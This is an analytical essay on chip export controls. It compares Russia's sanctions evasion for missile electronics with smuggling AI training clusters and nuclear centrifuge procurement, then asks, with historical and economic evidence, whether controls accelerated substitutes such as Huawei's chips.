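*The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia*, a 2025 Bank of Finland study, also uses a trade model to find that selective penalties on other countries' exports reduced Russia's imports of critical technology. But the effect is harder to see for China, by far the largest supplier. If Chinese banks had suddenly made the trade much riskier after the order, one might expect the premium that Russia paid China to jump, but Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate jump. Closing a smaller route such as India's can also send more business to China.

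### Why the supply recovered

Much of this trade never passes through a country that enforces the sanctions. Bilousova and colleagues traced $8.77 billion of high-priority goods through the supply chain for January to October 2023. Companies from the sanctioning countries were responsible for at least 44% of the goods, but factories in those countries made only 21%, dealers there sold 10%, and 5% were shipped from there. For example, a Chinese factory might make an American company's chip, and a Hong Kong dealer might sell it to Russia. American law probably forbids the sale, but the chip never passes through American customs.

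There are also too many dealers to watch. The largest seller of high-priority goods to Russia handled less than 2% of the trade, and the 15 largest together handled 14%. Chupilkin and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of imports of sanctioned Western-branded goods in their data involved a new combination of product, brand and exporting country. If a government blacklists one dealer, another can take its place without much money or skill.

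The goods themselves make this easy. Manufacturers produce ordinary chips in huge numbers for cars, appliances and industrial machines, and usually sell them through distributors who sell to other distributors. A design from the 1980s may still be in production, or in a warehouse somewhere. Russia buys so little of the world's supply that its orders hardly show in the total. (Soviet buyers had the same advantage with ordinary electronics during the Cold War.)

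### A month of missiles and a training cluster

A rough calculation shows why missile production could grow while total imports fell. Suppose a missile needs 200 foreign chips at $20 each. Russia was making about 115 missiles a month at the end of 2023, so it needed 23,000 chips a month, worth $460,000, or 0.2% of the value of the semiconductors it was importing. If the controls had stopped 90% of those imports, the rest would still have been worth about 45 times as much as the chips needed for missiles. Drones, radios and vehicles need many more chips, but the army can take what it needs first and leave the shortage to civilian industry.

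By comparison, a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs 29,000 H100s. Each eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10 kilowatts.

| | Chips for a month of missiles | Cluster for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 23,000 | 29,000 |
| Cost of the chips | $460,000 | At least $725 million |
| Weight | About 50 kilograms | About 470 tonnes, in 3,600 servers |
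| Electricity | Very little | About 45 megawatts with cooling |
| Chip designers | Dozens | Nvidia |
| Chips must work together | Only within each missile | Across the whole cluster |

The number of chips is about the same, but the AI chips cost more than a thousand times as much. They also come from a company that can find out a lot about where its large orders go. That makes the purchase much easier to notice, at least in principle. But Russia's trade each month was worth as much as 37,000 H100s at their normal price, so secret trade on that scale is clearly possible, as the smuggling into China also shows.

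Once the chips arrive, the size of the cluster is a problem for its owner only if someone is looking for it and can act. A government that wants the cluster will supply the electricity and won't report it. Export controls are therefore most likely to stop the chips before delivery. The power demand and the large building matter more under a treaty, because foreign inspectors could look for them.

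High chip prices also hurt AI developers much more than missile makers. If a missile costs a million dollars, paying four times as much for its chips adds only $12,000, or about 1%. The Chinese black market's markup of 50–100% would add at least $360–725 million to the cost of 29,000 H100s.

Cutting off new chips would hurt a missile factory more than an AI cluster. A missile destroys its chips when it explodes, so the factory needs new ones every month and would eventually stop production if its supply and stocks ran out. An AI chip can work for years. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, problems with its 16,384 H100s or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. Even if every interruption had meant a dead chip, at that rate the cluster would have lost only about 9% of its chips in a year.

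At the same rate, the cluster of 29,000 chips would have about 720 interruptions in 100 days. Its owner would need some spare chips, networking parts and engineers who could repair the machines without Nvidia's help. These needs could make a smuggled cluster slower and less reliable, but an embargo imposed after it was running would take years to shut it down. Occasionally stopping shipments therefore hinders AI training less than missile production, because the chips that get through accumulate.

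### Centrifuges for Pakistan and Iran

Nuclear programmes are in some ways a closer comparison. To enrich uranium for a bomb, a country can use gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast and slightly separate the lighter uranium atoms from the heavier ones. One centrifuge is almost useless on its own, so a plant needs thousands of them, connected in stages and running for months, as well as reliable electricity and replacements for those that break.

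Pakistan began its centrifuge programme in the mid-1970s with designs that A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had taken while working for a Dutch contractor. It bought many of the parts from European companies. Britain tightened its export controls after learning in 1978 of an order for electrical equipment, but Pakistan had already received some of it. By the mid-1980s, about a decade after the programme began, Pakistan could probably enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

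Iran started its centrifuge program in the mid-1980s and bought designs and parts from Khan's network, but did not begin enriching uranium at its Natanz plant until 2006. By 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. Export controls made materials and parts harder to get, but they weren't the only reason for the delay. Iran was at war with Iraq until 1988, had technical problems, and suspended enrichment work for part of the 2000s during negotiations.

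In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans compared nuclear weapons projects more generally and found that successful projects begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, while those begun later took about 17. He attributes the ten-year difference mainly to bad management in the countries that tried later, rather than to the nuclear export controls that suppliers started coordinating in the 1970s. The later average also isn't very reliable, because only three of the later projects in his comparison had succeeded.

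In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), Lisa Langdon Koch argues that even when the controls don't stop a programme, they push it towards slower and less efficient methods. R. Scott Kemp is more doubtful in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), because simple centrifuges use decades-old technology that many countries could master without outside help. Both views are plausible. Pakistan and Iran lost time when they could no longer buy parts abroad, but they could learn to make most of them themselves.

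A country that loses access to Nvidia's chips has a harder task, because it can't easily learn to make anything comparable. But smuggled AI servers arrive ready to use, whereas a buyer of centrifuge parts still had to build and run an enrichment plant before getting anything useful, which gave other governments years to respond.

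## Do export controls speed up the development of substitutes?

Export controls probably speed up the development of substitutes, mainly by giving domestic suppliers customers who would otherwise have bought abroad. Pakistan and Iran learnt to make centrifuge parts partly for this reason. But in the best-known computing cases, much of the work began before exports were refused. A country can also develop a stronger chip industry and still have far less computing power than it could have bought without the controls.

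### The argument that controls backfire

When export controls keep a company from buying the best foreign chips, it buys worse domestic ones. The domestic chipmaker then has money for research, customers who report faults, and programmers who have to write software for its chips, all of which improve the next version. The foreign seller loses revenue, and its government loses influence because it can't threaten to withhold chips the other country no longer buys.

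Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the best-known advocate of the view that export controls speed up the development of substitutes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, he told a podcast in 2026 that American policy had "already largely backfired". In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December, he said that restrictions could leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to grow, and added, "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G" (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). In his written Senate testimony two days later, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he argued only that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology and did not repeat the claim that the policy had backfired.

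Huang has an obvious commercial interest, worth billions of dollars according to The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026). But people who don't sell chips make similar arguments. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, argues that Washington is creating the rival it fears by pushing Chinese firms towards local suppliers. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, was more cautious, telling a House committee that the controls had slowed Chinese AI but "may ultimately accelerate China's chip development efforts" (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026).

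On the other side, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest too. Mueller accuses the leading AI companies of seeking protection from competition.

The 5G comparison is weak because American export controls did not create Huawei's lead in mobile networks. By 2011, the last large American makers of mobile network equipment had merged with or sold out to European rivals, so the United States had little left to sell.

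### India's PARAM

In the 1980s India wanted a Cray supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The United States refused the model India first asked for and approved a smaller one, under strict conditions. A second request, for the Indian Institute of Science, was unsuccessful. In 1988 the Indian government set up a centre, C-DAC, with about 375 million rupees (then roughly $27 million) and three years to build an Indian supercomputer.

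C-DAC finished the PARAM 8000 in 1991. It linked Transputers, British processors designed to work in parallel. With 256 of them, it had a peak speed of about a billion operations per second, roughly four times that of a single-processor Cray X-MP, though programmers had to divide their work into hundreds of pieces to approach that speed. India sold a few abroad.

The refusal clearly led to the founding of C-DAC. But India's national aeronautical laboratory had started building a parallel computer in 1986, and engineers in many countries were trying the same approach because ordinary processors had become cheap. India would probably have built parallel machines anyway, perhaps a few years later and with less money.

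PARAM did not keep pace with American supercomputers. The 1998 model peaked at about 100 billion operations per second, when the fastest American machine had already passed a trillion. It used processors from the American company Sun, and later models used chips from IBM and Intel. India had learnt to assemble supercomputers, but it still bought the processors, the hardest part to make, from abroad. Its weather-forecasting centre installed another Cray in 2018.

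### Tianhe-2 and Sunway TaihuLight

China's Tianhe-2 became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2013, using Intel processors. Its builders planned to roughly double its peak speed with newer Intel chips. The US government refused an export licence for them, and in February 2015 it put the university that built the machine on the Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The stated reason was work on nuclear weapons.

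In June 2016 a different Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place. It had 40,960 processors designed in China and performed 93 quadrillion operations per second on the ranking's standard test, nearly three times Tianhe-2's 34 quadrillion. People often cite this as proof that the ban backfired within 16 months.

The ban is very unlikely to have prompted the development of TaihuLight. Designing a new processor and building tens of thousands of them takes years, and a supercomputer in the city of Jinan had used an earlier Sunway processor in 2011, so TaihuLight was almost certainly well advanced before the ban. The Matrix-2000, a Chinese accelerator used in Tianhe-2 in place of the Intel chips that the ban blocked, is better evidence that controls speed up the development of substitutes. But the university presented its design in mid-2015, so the engineers must have started before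 the listing. The upgraded Tianhe-2 entered the ranking in 2018, about three years late, at 61 quadrillion operations per second.

TaihuLight was also less capable than its rank suggested. The standard test used for the ranking mostly multiplies matrices, which needs little data from memory for each calculation. On HPCG, a test closer to many scientific simulations, TaihuLight performed 0.37 quadrillion operations per second, compared with 0.58 for the older Tianhe-2. Its processors spent most of their time waiting for data from memory, and many Chinese AI chips have the same weakness.

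Still, the Sunway line kept pace better than PARAM did. TaihuLight held first place for two years, and in 2021 Chinese scientists published results from a successor that was about ten times as fast, close to the best American machines. A government that needs only one machine can ignore the price and the poor yield of the chips. China's chipmakers could also buy most of the foreign tools they wanted in those years, but they no longer can.

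### Satellites without American parts

The United States moved commercial communications satellites onto its list of munitions in March 1999, after American companies helped investigate the crash of a Chinese rocket. Exporters then needed State Department approval even to discuss technical details with foreign customers. The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, began selling satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no parts covered by the American arms-export rules. China could launch them on its own rockets, and did so from the mid-2000s.

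According to the American satellite industry's own figures, US companies' share of global satellite manufacturing revenue fell from about 63% in the three years before the change to about 42% in the years after it. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, because European companies were already strong competitors and orders collapsed everywhere after the telecoms bust of 2000. But buyers openly gave the American rules as a reason for choosing European satellites, which makes this the clearest case of an export control losing business for the country that imposed it.

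The "ITAR-free" satellite is a poor example of technological independence, however. In 2013 an American electronics company, Aeroflex, agreed to pay $8 million for exporting controlled components without the right licences, and some of those components had ended up in the "ITAR-free" satellites. Thales Alenia Space gave up the product line. European satellites performed as well as American ones, but Europe had been a leading space power before 1999. The controls diverted orders to an existing rival, which is much easier than creating one. A law passed at the start of 2013 allowed most commercial satellites to be removed from the munitions list.

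### Nvidia's shrinking share in China

Nvidia has lost much of the Chinese market, whatever the cause. The Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports Huang's estimate that the company's share was about 95% before the controls. The table gives research firms' figures, as reported by Chan, Tom's Hardware and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

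| Period | Nvidia | Chinese suppliers | Who calculated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | At least 90% | – | Cited by Chan |
| 2024 | 66% | – | Bernstein, a brokerage |
| 2025 | – | 41% | IDC, a market-research firm |
| First half of 2026 | 34% | At least 47% | IDC |

The 47% for 2026 consists of Huawei (28%), Alibaba's T-Head (7%), Cambricon (5%), Baidu's Kunlunxin (4%) and Hygon (3%). These are only five of the 11 Chinese suppliers IDC tracks, so the true total is higher. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) puts it above half.

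Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% in a year to 678,000 chips, which implies a drop of about 530,000. Huawei's shipments rose by at most 270,000, so Huawei alone replaced at most about half of the missing chips, and its chips are slower than Nvidia's best.

These figures are also hard to reconcile with Huang's statement on the podcast that Nvidia's share had "dropped to zero". EconoTimes reports that the H200s Nvidia shipped to customers in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July. That can't be more than a few tens of thousands of chips. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC does not say which products make up Nvidia's 34%, or whether it counted the banned B200 and B300. The chips other than H200s may be weaker legal chips, old stock or smuggled goods. If many are smuggled B200s, Nvidia's share of the computing power is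 far above 34%.

Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Cambricon, a Beijing company founded in 2016, briefly had the highest share price in China in August 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Its growth looks less certain than that price implied. It planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but its 5% of the market in the first half amounts to only about 100,000 chips.

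### Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips

Beijing caused part of Nvidia's decline. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) reports that Chinese companies need official approval to import even the Nvidia chips that American rules allow. For a time, Washington required buyers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing told technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. Nvidia took a $400 million charge on the H200 in the first half of its financial year and told investors that Chinese restrictions had stopped it from selling all the chips it had licences for.

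Beijing's refusal of the weaker H20 looks less like a negotiating tactic now than it did in December 2025, when McGuire argued that it was almost certainly a way to get better chips. His view was plausible then because China was so short of computing power. But Washington did offer better chips, with more than six times the H20's processing power, and Beijing still held most of them back. It may have been holding out for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but the simpler explanation is that it was protecting Huawei's customer base.

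This weakens the case for winning the market back through sales, since Beijing decides how large a share Nvidia may have. Huang could still reply that Beijing limits Nvidia purchases because the controls led it to avoid depending on American suppliers.

### Was China going to do this anyway?

China was trying to make its own chips long before the October 2022 export controls. Decades ago, the government founded the state-led chipmakers that preceded SMIC, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading every major part of the industry by 2030. A state investment fund, known as the Big Fund, started that year with about 139 billion yuan. Huawei launched its first large training chip, the Ascend 910, in August 2019.

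But the effort grew after each set of American restrictions. Chan says the Trump administration's measures against Huawei and advanced lithography, and later the controls of 2022 and 2023, put it into "high gear." The Big Fund raised about 204 billion yuan in its second round, in 2019, and 344 billion ($47 billion) in its third, in May 2024. Beijing might have enlarged the fund anyway as chip factories became more expensive, but the increase of nearly 70% fits the theory that controls speed up the development of substitutes.

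China would very likely have kept trying to replace foreign chips even if sales had continued. In the 2000s it bought high-speed trains from Japanese and European makers, required them to share technology, and then built its own industry, which now supplies almost the whole Chinese market. Continued chip sales would have made the policy more expensive, because private companies such as ByteDance would have resisted buying slower Chinese chips. The controls removed that resistance. DeepSeek, for instance, gave Huawei early access to its V4 model but gave none to Nvidia or AMD. Switching also takes less work now because programming Huawei's newest chips is more like using Nvidia's CUDA. Companies may keep developing software for Chinese chips even after the controls end.

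A stronger reply is that controls on chipmaking tools limit how many substitute chips China can make, however high demand is. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so an extra Nvidia chip sold in China today would probably not take a sale from Huawei. But it would lower the price Huawei can charge, which would leave less profit for new factories. The damage from refusing sales is therefore mostly in the future, and its size depends on whether China can buy or build the tools those factories need.

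McGuire calculated that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027, because SMIC can't make chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre class. Huawei has since brought its next chip forward, but that won't close the gap. Export controls on chipmaking tools may also create rival toolmakers. SMIC has begun testing a Chinese deep-ultraviolet lithography machine, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an extreme-ultraviolet machine. Chan thinks commercial use of the prototype is probably years away.

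Memory chips show how hard it is to tell whether export controls sped up a substitute. The United States restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, and CXMT was preparing limited production two years later, but it had reportedly made samples by the spring of 2024, before the restriction. Much of the money for its expansion now comes from a worldwide shortage of ordinary memory, which has little to do with export controls. The controls did give CXMT guaranteed buyers for HBM that was expensive and often faulty, and probably led it to start production sooner.

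### What economists have measured

The best evidence that restricted companies turn to domestic suppliers comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024). They took 732 Chinese organisations that the US government had put on its export-control lists and matched the companies among them with records of who supplies whom. They then compared American suppliers of the listed companies with other American firms in the same industry and size group.

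The listed companies replaced lost American suppliers with new Chinese ones and bought more from existing suppliers in other countries, including the Dutch lithography company ASML. This confirms the first step of Huang's argument, that controls redirect orders. It doesn't show that the new suppliers' products were as good as the American ones, or that the redirected orders made them improve faster.

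The American suppliers lost 2.5% of their stock-market value on average when the government listed one of their customers, or $857 million each and $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits and employment fell, and in the next three years they didn't find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries. Their investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly, however, so the study gives little support to the fear that controls starve American companies of investment. (It did not measure that fear directly, because capital spending excludes most research.)

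Nvidia is in a much better position than those companies because demand for its chips is worldwide. S&P Global (2026) reports that Nvidia forecast about $108 billion in revenue for one quarter while assuming no revenue from Chinese data centres. Huang valued the Chinese market at $50 billion in 2025. If that is an annual figure, losing the whole market would cost Nvidia about 12% of its present sales, or less if demand elsewhere exceeds what it can supply.

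Studies of patents give a more mixed picture. In *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling* (2024), Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei measured how much the two countries' patents in each field draw on each other. In fields where these links weakened, Chinese firms produced more patents but became less productive and less valuable. This is consistent with companies spending their research budgets on reinventing things they used to buy. But links can weaken for many reasons besides export controls.

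Two studies of other industries support the claim that restrictions can cause innovation. Laura Alfaro and colleagues (2025) examined China's limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and found that patents and exports rose in the industries outside China that depended most on rare earths. Réka Juhász (2018) studied the Napoleonic Wars, when fighting disrupted British trade with some parts of France more than others. The regions that lost access to British yarn built more mechanised spinning capacity and still had more of it decades later. Unlike the French spinners, who could get the new spinning machines, China's AI chipmakers can't get the best chipmaking machines.

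### How to tell acceleration from growth that was coming anyway

Juhász's method suggests how to settle the question for chips. Researchers need to compare products or companies that lost access with similar ones that didn't, before and after the controls:

effect of controls = change in the restricted group − change in the unrestricted group

Suppose research spending rose by 60% at Chinese companies that lost an American supplier and by 45% at similar companies that didn't. Only 15 percentage points could then be due to the controls, and the rest would come from subsidies, rising demand for AI and other things that affected both groups. Chipmaking allows similar comparisons because the controls cover only some tools. If Chinese firms have replaced the covered tools much faster than uncovered tools that are equally hard to replace, the controls probably caused the difference.

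Comparing restricted companies with unrestricted ones would probably understate how much export controls speed up substitution, because the controls can also push unrestricted companies toward substitutes. Companies that can still buy American goods may start looking for Chinese suppliers in case they are restricted next. Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list.

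Loosening the controls would be another test of Huang's claim. If he is right, Chinese companies should order fewer Ascends when they can buy Nvidia chips, and Huawei should cut its expansion plans. The approval of the H200 in January 2026 could have tested this, but Beijing limited imports of the chip.

Even if export controls greatly speed up the development of substitutes, the extra chips might not make up for the lost imports. McGuire's example of open sales is 3 million H200s a year, or about 3 million H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about a third of that in 2028, so China would be worse off that year even if the controls had caused all of Huawei's output. But if Beijing would never have let in more than the 600,000 or so H200s reportedly held up in Hong Kong, the controls would make up for the lost imports in 2028 by causing 60% of Huawei's output.
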